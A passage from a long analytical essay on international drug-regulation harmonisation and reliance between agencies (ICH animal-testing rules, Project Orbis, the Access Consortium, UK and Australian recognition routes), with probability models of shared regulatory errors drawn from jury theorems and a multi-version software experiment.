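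Problems soon appeared. Companies mostly chose the p53 mouse, which lacks a tumour-suppressing gene. By the mid-2000s it had given negative results for all five drugs submitted to the EMA with this test and for 16 of the 17 submitted to the FDA. Most of those 16 had tested positive both for DNA damage in the laboratory and for tumours in rats. Another engineered mouse gave positive results for 60 per cent of the drugs tested in it and submitted to the FDA. It became unpopular with companies, though scientists also suspected that skin wounds were causing some of its tumours.

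Regulators responded by recommending 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15. Suppose a drug gives tumours to one mouse in ten. In a group of 15, there is a 79 per cent chance of at least one animal developing a tumour, and in a group of 25 the chance is 93 per cent. In a group of 50, the usual size in the long studies, at least one almost always would.

Abraham and Ballinger see this history as regulatory capture, in which an agency gradually comes to favour the interests of the industry it oversees until a crisis forces it to recover. They reject the rival view that regulators and companies were simply learning about a new science together. Industry's control of the validation supports their account. But in the NIH interview, Contrera says the FDA's own negotiators proposed the engineered mice, partly to reduce reliance on the two-year test, which nobody had validated either.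 Companies disliked the idea at first, fearing tumours they wouldn't know how to explain away. In a separate article, Abraham and Ballinger also attribute the change partly to scientists in US government institutions. Capture seems to describe how regulators handled the validation better than it explains where the new test came from.

Regulators have also disagreed about how much the compromise changed. In a 2013 notice, the EMA's *ICH guideline S1*, ICH's regulators maintained that the talks "did not really change the basic strategy" of testing in two species. Contrera believed in 2003 that European regulators generally ignored the engineered-mouse results. If he was right, Europe had in practice obtained the one-species standard it wanted.

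In August 2022, ICH went further and allowed sponsors to argue that a two-year rat study would add nothing to the other evidence on a drug. The rat study had also lost support among scientists. According to *Prediction of the Carcinogenic Potential of Human Pharmaceuticals*, too many compounds cause tumours in these studies, perhaps only because the animals take high doses for so long.

This time regulators tested the change before adopting it. In the *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (2024), sponsors predicted what their rat studies would find and whether the results would matter. Up to five agencies reviewed each prediction separately, without knowing the drug or the company, and waited for the results. Sponsors thought the rat study was unnecessary for 31 of the 45 drugs. All the regulators agreed with the sponsor on 12 of those drugs, about 27 per cent of the 45, and no regulator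 agreed on seven.

Abraham and Ballinger warned in 2012 that many in the industry saw the loss of the long mouse study as a step towards ending long rodent studies altogether. The 2022 revision moves in that direction, but it is based on much better evidence than the 1997 compromise was.

### The length of animal studies

Companies also give animals repeated doses of a drug for months to see which organs it harms. They use a rodent, usually the rat, and a non-rodent, often the dog. ICH's regulators settled on six months for rodents without much difficulty, and *A Critical Review of the Optimum Duration of Chronic Rodent Testing* also considers six months adequate for pharmaceuticals. For non-rodents, Europe wanted six months and the FDA wanted a year, so companies ran partly overlapping studies of both lengths. The ICH rule, which the three founding regulators endorsed in 1998, is nine months.

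The regulators based this on 16 cases from their own files in which they could compare results at six and twelve months. The FDA's *Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1999) describes the results. In some cases the longer study added nothing. In others the regulators couldn't agree whether the two studies were similar enough to compare. In "a number of cases" harm appeared by twelve months but not by six, and the regulators concluded that a nine-month study would, or could, have detected it. They didn't agree on whether these findings mattered for patients.

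Harmonising upwards would have required twelve-month studies everywhere. Sixteen cases are few, and the conclusion about nine months was inferred from studies of other lengths. Abraham and Reed, in *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, argue that regulators and companies used talk of innovation and scientific progress to justify looser toxicology standards. This only partly describes the nine-month rule, because regulators did loosen the American standard but openly admitted in their published reasoning that they disagreed about the evidence.

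The FDA also kept some freedom. When it published the guideline, it added that twelve-month studies might be more appropriate for the first drug of a new type, and for long-term treatments approved on short trials that use surrogate endpoints (measures, such as the amount of virus in the blood, that stand in for a benefit patients would notice). Regulators have little other evidence of long-term harm for these drugs. The EU continued to accept six-month studies, including under a broader ICH guideline from 2009, according to EUPATI (2015), a training resource for patients.

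European reviewers may nevertheless have lost some data. When a drug was intended for both markets, they could consult the year of data produced to meet American requirements, even though their own rules didn't require it. Under the ICH rule, they usually get nine months of data.

Abraham and Reed (2003), in *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines*, raise a concern that applies to both kinds of animal test: ICH may have turned past permissive decisions into future scientific standards. If regulators had often approved drugs despite tumours in mice, negotiators could cite those approvals as proof that mouse studies were useless. But the approvals show only that regulators gave the tumours little weight, perhaps wrongly.

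### Lexchin on Canada

Joel Lexchin, an emergency physician and professor of health policy, accepts that harmonisation could help a country such as Canada. In 2009 Health Canada had 1,040 staff for comparable work to the FDA's drug and biologics programmes, which had 4,816. But he argues that Canada has been harmonising downwards. Although Health Canada was only an observer at ICH, it adopted 16 ICH guidelines between 1993 and 1999 and expected to adopt 18 more within a few months. It posted drafts on its website for comment but held no public meetings about them, and Lexchin found no sign that anyone had analysed the guidelines' effect on Canadian regulation.

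One of his main examples doesn't involve an ICH guideline. Until 2000, Health Canada had 60 days to review an application for a clinical trial before the sponsor could go ahead. It then proposed cutting this to 48 hours for phase 1 trials, in part to give industry "internationally competitive review times". Nearly everyone who responded to the consultation opposed the plan, so Health Canada settled on 30 days, which was half the original time and the same as in the United States.

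Lexchin's better evidence is that Canada chose not to copy higher standards from other regulators. The FDA published edited versions of its reviewers' comments and required companies to register trials and post results. Health Canada modelled its public summaries on the EMA's less detailed reports, and after five years of discussion it still had no rule on registering trials. Britain and Australia aimed to process reports of adverse reactions within days, but Health Canada rejected a comparable target. A government that wanted the highest common standard would have adopted some of these practices.

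He also warns that a country that relies on the work of American or European regulators may lose the experts it needs to disagree with them. He compares this to the exodus of Canadian aerospace engineers after the government cancelled the Avro Arrow fighter in the 1950s. He argues that Canada might need to disagree because foreign agencies have their own weaknesses. Under President George W. Bush, the FDA repeatedly refused to allow sales of the morning-after pill without a prescription, and a senior FDA official resigned because she believed the agency was disregarding the science. In April 2008, more than a quarter of the EMA experts with up-to-date declarations of interests had high-risk conflicts.

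Lexchin's warning is plausible, but he doesn't show that the loss had happened. His staffing figures cover a single year, so they show that Health Canada was small but not whether it was shrinking. Health Canada could still review evidence independently in 2015, when it joined the rat-study evaluation as one of the five agencies.

### Companies as co-authors of the rules

After the diabetes drug Mediator killed an estimated 500 to 2,000 people in France, the country's health authorities promised stricter criteria for approving medicines. In the legal study *Global harmonization through public-private partnership*, Dagron (2012) examines whether France could still set such criteria alone. ICH guidelines aren't law, but the EMA's procedures describe European scientific guidelines, including those from ICH, as having a "quasi-binding character". EU law requires every application to take them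 into account, and sponsors must justify any departure from them. Dagron concludes that national regulators now find it extremely difficult to change the criteria alone. The FDA's exceptions for twelve-month studies show that a large regulator can still do so, but a company might skip a small market that asked for an extra study.

ICH is only one cause of this loss of control. The MSF Access Campaign, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, attributes the loss first to the drug industry's expansion across borders, and says industrialised countries then promoted harmonisation.

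Dagron objects mainly to how ICH made its rules. Industry associations had equal standing with regulators, and an industry federation ran the secretariat. The working groups met in private and published no record of how they reached agreement. European regulators' experts had to follow rules on conflicts of interest, but the industry's experts did not. ICH expected all experts to represent the views of the body that sent them.

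These arrangements matter more when a guideline involves a political or ethical choice. ICH's guideline on patient exposure, for example, recommends following 300 to 600 patients for six months for drugs intended for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening. Regulators knew some harms appear later. Dagron calls this a political choice, because it accepts less knowledge before approval and relies on regulators to withdraw dangerous drugs quickly afterwards. Similarly, ICH's 1996 guideline on clinical practice allows some research on people who can't consent and won't benefit, provided the foreseeable risks are "low". European human rights rules require "minimal" risk, which Dagron considers stricter.

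Berman (2012), in *The Distributional Effects of Transnational Pharmaceutical Regulation*, gives the main defence of industry's role. Regulators are short of staff and money, and company scientists often know the newest techniques best. Without their help, regulators might write rules that are out of date or impossible to follow. Patient groups had no seat at ICH, though they could comment on drafts. But when the FDA invited comments on the nine-month rule in November 1997, it received none in two months, and ICH's regulators adopted the text unchanged.

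Dagron and Berman wrote about ICH before its main reforms. Those reforms gave regulators the final say, which answered the complaint that companies could vote on their own rules. They also admitted more countries, which partly answered the complaint that a few rich countries decided for everyone else. But company experts still help write the first draft, and the working group drops the options its members can't agree on before regulators vote.

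Industry influence hasn't always lowered standards. Dagron notes that ICH tightened its specifications for pharmaceutical ingredients, sometimes without a clear gain in safety. Berman finds that ICH's guidelines on manufacturing and clinical practice raised costs, which hurt smaller companies and publicly funded researchers most. But the guidelines also improved the scientific capacity of the companies and countries that adopted them. Abraham and Reed's four areas therefore don't represent all of ICH's work. One possible explanation for both sets of findings is that large research companies benefit from lighter testing of new drugs and also from demanding factory rules that their smaller rivals struggle to meet.

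### Lower standards and identical standards

Standards can fall without a loss of variety, and the reverse is also possible, though critics often treat the two as the same problem. Suppose two countries use different tests, each of which misses 30 per cent of dangerous drugs, and the misses are unrelated. Both countries will then miss the same 9 per cent of dangerous drugs. If both switch to a single better test that misses only 20 per cent, each country has a higher standard than before, but both now miss the same 20 per cent, and neither can warn the other about those drugs.

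Cancer testing is mainly an example of lowered standards. The major regulators had the same two-species rule before ICH, so the 1997 compromise weakened a standard they already shared. The nine-month rule is an example of both lowered standards and weaker independent checks, because it cut the American requirement and removed most of the difference between American and European practice. The manufacturing guidelines may have weakened only the independent checks, since they raised standards while making them more alike.

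National rules disappeared quickly in some areas. In 1992 the FDA proposed its own approach to toxicity testing. By November 1997, according to the FDA's *Draft Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1997), final or draft ICH texts had replaced its sections on reproductive harm, on doses for cancer studies, and on the timing and length of animal studies. The 2015 reform made ICH more representative, but it also brought the same guidelines to more countries, so more regulators will share any blind spot in them.

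The evaluation of rat studies included an example of such a blind spot. One sponsor predicted that its drug was unlikely to cause cancer in rats or people. In a six-month study the rats' uteruses became markedly heavier, but neither the sponsor nor any of the regulators recognised this as a warning. The two-year study then found uterine cancer in rats at exposures only a few times higher than those in patients. Nobody yet knew whether the finding applied to people, but it contradicted the original assessment of low risk. The agencies had reviewed the sponsor's document separately and all missed the warning, so another agency with the same document and scientific assumptions would probably have missed it too.

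## The case for relying on another regulator's review

In the rat-study evaluation, several agencies read the same document from the sponsor and all missed the same warning. Critics see such cases as a reason to seek more varied evidence. Advocates of reliance conclude from them that when five countries review the same dossier under the same guidelines, the fifth review will seldom find anything the first four missed, and that the fifth country could spend the money on something else.

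The World Health Organization supports reliance mainly because many countries can't employ all the specialists that a full review of a new drug needs. *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) supports reliance as a general principle, so that national staff can concentrate on work no foreign agency can do for them, such as monitoring side effects, checking medicines already on sale, and overseeing local factories and distributors. Kenya's regulator, for example, could rely on the FDA's judgment of whether a trial shows that a drug works, and use its own staff to look for badly stored batches in Nairobi warehouses.

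Under WHO's principle, the national agency still makes the decision. Some economists and legislators would go further and let approval abroad count as approval at home. The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that the United States should accept drugs that other countries with competent regulators have approved. Patients who would benefit from a drug go without it while a second agency reads the file, and they gain little from the wait if that agency nearly always agrees with the first. In 2015 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would have given the FDA 30 days to decide on certain drugs already approved in countries such as Japan or Canada, and would have let Congress overrule a refusal. The bill did not become law. In 2023 Britain's chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised "rapid, often near automatic sign-off" for medical products that regulators in selected countries had authorised, as RAPS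 (2024) reported.

A weakness of automatic acceptance is that the sponsor can choose which regulator to persuade. Suppose a country accepts approvals from any of seven agencies, each of which approves 10 per cent of bad drugs. If their mistakes were unrelated and the sponsor applied to all seven, a bad drug would have a 52 per cent chance of winning at least one approval. Real agencies' mistakes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a country that recognises many regulators still tends to adopt the most lenient decision among them.

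### Europe's single procedure

European governments tried a weak form of recognition first. Under a procedure from the mid-1970s, a company with approval in one member state could ask others to accept it. The other states had to take the first approval into account, but they could object. The committee that considered their objections could give only a non-binding opinion. National agencies objected to almost every application.

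In 1995 the EU introduced a central procedure, in which one application leads to one authorisation for the whole Union. This procedure is now compulsory for biotechnology drugs and for new drugs for cancer, HIV and several other diseases. Lee concluded from this history that looser arrangements might fail, but also thought politics and economics would probably stop the ICH countries from centralising as far as Europe had.

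The central procedure relies on more than one reading of the dossier. The committee's two lead assessors, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, each draw on a team of national experts. Traditionally, each team has written its own assessment by about day 80, so the committee has begun its discussion with two assessments. The other members then comment, and by day 120 the committee sends the sponsor one list of questions. TGA's *Comparable overseas regulators (CORs) for prescription medicines* (2019) lists the papers from each stage, including a joint assessment report and a list of outstanding issues at day 180, a month before the committee's opinion is due.

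The EU had 15 member states in 1995, so two assessments replaced as many as 15. The second team gives some protection against anything the first overlooks, but less than a separate agency would, because both teams follow the same guidelines and report to the same committee. According to EMA (2026), officials at a February 2026 meeting expected the EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to apply from 2028 and to give patients and health professionals votes on that committee.

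Europe could centralise because its members share courts, legislation and a Commission whose authorisations bind them all. Regulators elsewhere have no such framework. In the four newer arrangements, they share some of the review work but leave each decision to the national agency.

### Project Orbis

The FDA's cancer centre started Project Orbis in May 2019 so that several countries could review promising cancer drugs at about the same time. Its partners are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to FDA's *Project Orbis*. A review works roughly as follows:

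1. FDA reviewers or the sponsor propose a drug, usually one with impressive results or for patients with few other treatments. The FDA asks its partners whether they want to take part, and the sponsor gives the agencies permission to share confidential information.
2. The sponsor applies to the FDA and the partners. In a Type A review, a partner receives the application within a month of the FDA. In a Type B review it comes later, though the reviews may still overlap. In a Type C review, the partner receives the FDA's reviews but doesn't join the meetings between countries.
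3. The sponsor sets out its position in a document called the Assessment Aid, and in Type A and B reviews the agencies assess that position together. They hold regular calls, and they normally show one another their questions before sending them to the sponsor. The FDA also shares its data analyses.
4. Each agency makes its own decision, on its own timetable, and negotiates its own label.

FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* states that each agency conducts its own review, but Australia's review can be quite limited. TGA's *Project Orbis* says the agency generally uses the FDA's assessment document instead of its own evaluation report. TGA staff may add reports on matters specific to Australia, particularly the risk management plan and manufacturing quality. A 2026 comparison of cancer approvals also found signs that Australia relies on FDA reviews.

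The programme is already large, with a total of 633 applications for 79 products, according to an FDA interview. By September 2023 the TGA alone had approved about 25 new medicines and 35 new uses of existing ones through it. Partner agencies have asked to extend the programme to more countries and to diseases other than cancer, but the FDA can't add countries for now.

### The Access Consortium

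In Orbis, the FDA does the largest share of the work. The Access Consortium instead divides the work among five smaller agencies. Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland formed it in 2007, and Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has taken a full part since January 2021. The Access Consortium's *Operational Procedures* (2021), last revised in June 2025, set out how a shared review works. With three agencies, it might go like this:

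1. At least three months before applying, the sponsor asks the agencies for a shared review. It is expected to send all of them the same Modules 2 to 5.
2. The agencies split the dossier. Australia might take manufacturing quality, Canada the animal studies and Switzerland the clinical trials. Each has 90 days to assess its module and draft questions, and each also reviews its own regional Module 1.
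3. For the next 25 days the agencies check one another's reports. They can consult the underlying modules, add questions and carry out extra work that their national rules require.
4. On day 120 the sponsor receives one combined list of questions. It has 30 or 60 days to answer.
5. The agencies assess the answers and check one another's reports again. The shared work should take no more than 180 days, excluding the sponsor's time.
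6. Each agency makes its own decision, often after consulting its own advisory committee. If one refuses the drug, the others can still approve it.

In this example, one agency spends 90 days on the clinical trials while the other two spend 25 days checking all the reports they didn't write. Three approvals would therefore rest on one full clinical assessment and two shorter checks of it. If the agencies find a problem with the data and can't resolve it together, each can ask for more information and do a further review.

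The agencies are trying to make the process faster. In June 2025 they updated a pilot for drugs that treat serious conditions with no existing treatment. According to MHRA's *Access Consortium sets 2026 priorities to accelerate work-sharing and improve patient access* (2026), the heads of the agencies agreed in March 2026 to shorten response times to sponsors, and the agencies are building a shared digital platform. The TGA has also been reviewing how Access operates, after feedback from sponsors and its own staff. Simpson (2026), in *Prescription Medicines Authorisation Branch Update*, reports workshops between the agencies from April to September 2026, with a more uniform process to follow late in the year.

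Simpson, a senior TGA official, values Access mainly because it can shorten the gap between a sponsor's application to the FDA and its application in Australia. That is a sensible target, since companies' late filing causes much of the delay in smaller markets. Access's five member countries have a combined population of more than 150 million, so a joint application gives a company more reason to file early than an application to any one of them would.

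### Using foreign reports in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia also let a sponsor wait until another regulator has finished its review and then submit that regulator's reports with its application. Britain's scheme, the International Recognition Procedure, began in January 2024. Despite its name, it is a form of reliance, because the MHRA still carries out a targeted assessment and can refuse the drug.

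MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* (2025) lists the regulators of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States, the EU and its close neighbours. The sponsor submits the dossier that one of them approved, all versions of that regulator's assessment reports and a list of any differences. The application then follows one of two routes.

Recognition A takes 60 days. The foreign approval must be no more than two years old, and the drug must be made the same way. Recognition B takes 110 days, plus up to 60 for the sponsor to answer questions. It covers older approvals and applications that need closer review, such as those for the first drug of a new type, gene and cell therapies, or drugs tested in trials without a comparison group. An application also goes to Recognition B if the foreign assessment was based on a guideline that Britain hasn't adopted. If serious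 objections remain at day 110, the MHRA takes advice from its expert commission and moves the drug to the ordinary 210-day timetable.

These conditions make the scheme more cautious than the near automatic approval Hunt promised. Many of the most novel drugs can't use the 60-day route. Some foreign approvals also help sponsors more than others. According to Pink Sheet's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* (2025), an MHRA spokesperson said that applications based on EU approvals qualified for Recognition A more often than those based on US or Canadian approvals. In July 2026, MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* (2026) clarified which products the scheme covers, when the agency can extend the timetable and how the rules apply to gene and cell therapies.

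Australia has accepted reports from what it calls comparable overseas regulators (CORs) since 2018. Under the COR-A route, TGA staff critically review the foreign reports and do their own evaluation of only the Australian label, the information for doctors and, where necessary, the risk management plan. Under COR-B, they also assess some extra data, such as tests from a new factory or an update to a pivotal trial. TGA's *Performance Report 2024-25* (2026) gives the results for new medicines, including biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs), in the year to June 2025.

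| Route | New medicines approved | Time limit or target (working days) | Median time (working days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54 | 255 | 196 |
| Priority | 8 | 150 | 150 |
| COR-A | 3 | 120 | 110 |
| COR-B | 5 | 175 | 162 |

COR-A saved 86 working days, or about four months, compared with a standard review. But only eight of the 70 medicines used either COR route, and COR-B was slower than priority review, in which the TGA does a full assessment with more staff. Sponsors using foreign reports must also wait for the foreign approval before applying. An agency with enough reviewers may therefore be able to get much of the speed of reliance while still doing its own assessment. This is harder when applications are rising, and the TGA received a record number in 2025.

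The figures probably understate how much Australia relies on foreign work overall. The TGA processes Orbis applications through its ordinary routes, so some of the other 62 medicines may also have depended partly on FDA reviews.

### When several approvals contain one assessment

Suppose country A reviews a drug, B approves it because A did, and C approves it because B did. A doctor in C may find the three approvals reassuring, but only A has assessed the evidence, and B and C have repeated any mistake it made.

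Britain and Australia both have rules against chains of reliance. The MHRA won't accept a foreign assessment that relied on another regulator's, and the TGA requires the foreign report to be a full original evaluation. Under the TGA's criteria, the COR routes also exclude any drug that any country has refused or delayed, or whose application the sponsor has withdrawn anywhere. Britain requires the sponsor to disclose and explain refusals or withdrawals at Britain's other reference regulators, but doesn't exclude the drug. Australia's rule makes it harder for a sponsor to shop for a lenient regulator, but it works only if some other agency has examined the drug closely enough to refuse it.

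The British rule also has a gap, because the MHRA accepts approvals from Access reviews in which it took no part. If Switzerland led the clinical review in the earlier example, a sponsor could use the resulting Australian approval to apply in Britain. Four countries would then have approved the drug after a single full assessment of its clinical trials.

A subtler problem can arise even when every agency does its own review. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described informational cascades, in which people sensibly set aside their own evidence because of what others have already decided. Suppose good and bad drugs are equally common, each agency's review is right 70 per cent of the time, and the agencies' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose also that the agencies decide in turn, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them.

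1. Agency A follows its own review and approves the drug.
2. B's review is also favourable, so B approves it too. Had the review been unfavourable, the evidence would have been evenly balanced, and B would have followed its own review and refused.
3. C's review is unfavourable. But C knows that two reviews were favourable, and two outweigh one, so it approves the drug.
4. D knows that C would have approved the drug whatever its own review found. C's approval therefore tells D nothing, and D is in the same position as C was. So is E.

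A and B both approve 9 per cent of bad drugs, and the other three agencies then approve them too. If each agency had followed only its own review, all five would have approved about 0.2 per cent of bad drugs. C still has good reason to take the earlier decisions into account, because doing so raises its share of correct decisions from 70 to 78 per cent. Each later agency improves its own decisions this way, but its approval gives everyone else less information about the drug.

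Sharing reports can prevent this kind of cascade. If D could read C's unfavourable review, it would know the evidence was weaker than three approvals suggested. Australia asks for complete, unredacted reports, including the foreign regulator's questions to its advisory bodies and their deliberations, which gives its staff a chance to find doubts like C's. But an agency that hasn't done its own review may have no doubts to record.

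Defenders of reliance reply that a small agency's own review may be worse than a larger agency's. Suppose a large agency misses 10 of every 100 flawed applications and a small one misses 40. Following the large agency cuts the small country's misses from 40 to 10, a substantial gain for its patients. Less obviously, if the small agency would have caught six of those ten, nobody catches them now, and the large agency's patients lose a warning too. The small country has little reason to pay for a review that mainly protects people elsewhere. It could get most of the benefit of both reviews by reading the large agency's report and then checking the parts of the dossier where a mistake would do the most harm.

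WHO's argument for moving staff to inspections and safety monitoring is also reasonable, since these can reveal problems that no dossier contains. But the argument depends on governments keeping the staff. A finance ministry may see shorter reviews as a reason to cut the agency's budget, and an agency that charges sponsors for reviews may earn less from them. Lexchin's warning about lost expertise also applies, because an agency needs people who can review a trial to notice when another regulator's review is poor.

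Joint review deals better with the problem of cascades, because agencies can discuss their doubts before any of them commits to a decision. According to the FDA, the first Orbis review, of a drug combination for endometrial cancer in 2019, aimed to find differences between the Australian, Canadian and American teams. The teams found only minor differences in the labels, and Canada approved a slightly different use. When agencies share questions, one agency can also learn of another's suspicion in time to ask the sponsor about it.

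The same discussions can hide disagreement from outsiders. When partners announce matching decisions, outsiders can't tell whether the partners' reviewers agreed from the start or some deferred to the FDA, which has far more staff. Separate assessments written before the discussion would help show which happened. Europe's two teams have traditionally produced such assessments. In an Access review, the agencies also write their first reports before exchanging them, but each report covers a different part of the dossier, so no trial gets two full readings that could be compared.

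## How shared evidence ties regulators' errors together

A second full review of a trial is useful only if the second reviewer could notice something the first missed. Suppose a sponsor follows its patients for six months, and the drug starts to damage their livers in the ninth month. Nothing in the dossier shows the damage, so every team of reviewers will miss it. This is an evidence error, a wrong decision caused by evidence that would mislead any competent reviewer.

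Suppose the damage did appear during the trial, as raised liver enzymes in four patients, and a reviewer wrongly blamed another medicine the patients were taking. This is a judgement error, and a second reviewer has a good chance of catching it. Adding reviewers can therefore reduce judgement errors, but reducing evidence errors requires more or different evidence.

### A model of several regulators and one dossier

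Let q be the chance that the evidence on a bad drug would mislead any competent reviewer. Let r be the chance that a reviewer with sound evidence misreads it and approves the drug anyway. If n regulators review the same dossier and misread it independently of one another, the chance that they all approve the bad drug is

q + (1 − q)rⁿ

The first term covers the case where the evidence is misleading and every reviewer approves. The second covers the case where the evidence is sound but every reviewer happens to misread it. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term quickly but does not change the first.

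The table uses illustrative numbers, with r at 10 per cent and q at zero or 2 per cent. In the last column, the regulators' dossiers come from different trials, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being misleading.

| Regulators | All approve a bad drug: evidence never misleads | All approve: one shared dossier, q = 2% | All approve: separate dossiers, q = 2% each |
|---|---|---|---|
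| 1 | 10% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 0.002% |

When regulators share a dossier, the second is valuable and the third still helps a little. More regulators add almost nothing, because the figure cannot fall below 2 per cent however many there are, so even a hundred of them do worse than two regulators with separate evidence.

### Juries that hear the same evidence

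The same problem arises in the theory of voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a large jury can be far more reliable than its members. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three jurors is right 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. The figure approaches 100 per cent as the jury grows.

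Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this result doesn't apply to most real juries and expert panels. Condorcet's theorem requires each juror to have a separate source of information about the crime, but jurors in court all hear the same witnesses. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that ten jurors have voted to acquit. You would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the jurors' mistakes were unrelated, the first ten votes wouldn't change what you expect from the eleventh.

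In Dietrich and List's model of a jury, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. They prove that as the jury grows, its majority becomes certain to reach the verdict that an ideal reader of the evidence would reach. The chance that this verdict is correct approaches, but never exceeds, the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

Their model also shows how much confidence a doctor should take from several approvals. Suppose half of all applications are for bad drugs, the evidence is misleading 2 per cent of the time, and each regulator reads it correctly 90 per cent of the time. One approval makes it 88 per cent likely that the drug is good. Three approvals raise this to 97.9 per cent, and a thousand would raise it only to 98. No number of approvals based on the same dossier could give a doctor 99 per cent certainty.

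Shared evidence limits how reliable a group's decision can be, however many members the group has. Other kinds of dependence do less lasting damage. Earlier researchers studied juries in which some members follow an opinion leader, much as agencies do in an informational cascade, or belong to a few schools of thought. In those models a larger jury still approaches certainty, though more slowly, provided the votes aren't too closely correlated.

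Keeping reviewers apart doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who shared economic theories and had all seen bank balance sheets that looked safe. Regulators who follow ICH guidelines share both the sponsor's evidence and many of the methods for judging it.

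None of this makes extra reviewers useless. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest version of Condorcet's theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. The gain may soon become tiny, however. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n sources estimate the same quantity equally well, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging them is then as good as averaging this many independent sources:

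n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are worth only two.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

The formula for regulators assumes that judgement errors, at least, are unrelated. A software experiment from the 1980s gives a reason to doubt this.

Engineers had proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and use the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, two would rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine.

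The students wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

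Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two occasions.

About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others had forgotten one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Being taught together doesn't explain the shared faults, since they involved students from both universities. In a questionnaire, the students named similar parts of the task as the hardest.

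Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused the shared faults, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. In drug review terms, the students had sound evidence but still made the same errors of judgement. Drug reviewers may do the same when a dossier contains a statistical problem that is easy to miss, or a warning sign like the heavier uteruses in the rat-study evaluation.

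Suppose, again for illustration, that the evidence never misleads and a reviewer still approves 10 per cent of bad drugs on average, but some dossiers are harder to judge than others. Nine in ten are easy, with an error rate of 5 per cent, and the rest are hard, with an error rate of 55 per cent. Three reviewers now all approve a bad drug 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent when their errors are unrelated. With five reviewers, the chance that all approve it falls to 0.5 per cent, so adding reviewers still helps, but much less than it would if their errors were unrelated.

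The experiment is a limited guide to regulators. It used one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded that separate versions might still improve reliability, but by less than the theory predicted. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Drug reviewers err far more often than these programs did, so their rate of shared errors could be quite different. But they also have more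 in common than the students did, because regulators meet twice a year to agree on how to do the work.

### What 1,500 patients can show

Evidence errors depend on what sponsors have to find out before they apply. ICH's E1 guideline on patient exposure, which Dagron called a political choice, sets how much safety data sponsors need for drugs that treat non-life-threatening conditions and are used continuously or repeatedly for more than six months. The guideline took effect in Europe in June 1995, and the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) gives the text.

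E1 puts the expected total number of people who have taken the drug at about 1,500, including those who took it only briefly. Of these, 300 to 600 should have taken it for six months and 100 for a year. The reasoning is that most side effects first appear within a few months. The six-month group is meant to show whether common side effects become more or less frequent over time, and to reveal delayed ones that affect roughly 0.5 to 5 per cent of patients. E1 describes the size of the one-year group as largely a matter of judgement and practicality. Under E1, trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

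A simple calculation called the rule of three shows what a clean result from a group of this size can establish.

1. If a drug harms a fraction p of the people who take it, the chance that one person escapes is 1 − p.
2. The chance that n people all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, set this chance at 5 per cent, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
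4. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed that their operations had no complications. They credited it to a Canadian statistician, Hanley, and advised using it for groups of more than 30. Applied to E1, it gives these limits:

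| Group in E1 | Number of people | Highest risk compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the drug | 1,500 | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| Six months of treatment | 300 to 600 | 1% to 0.5% |
| One year of treatment | 100 | 3% |

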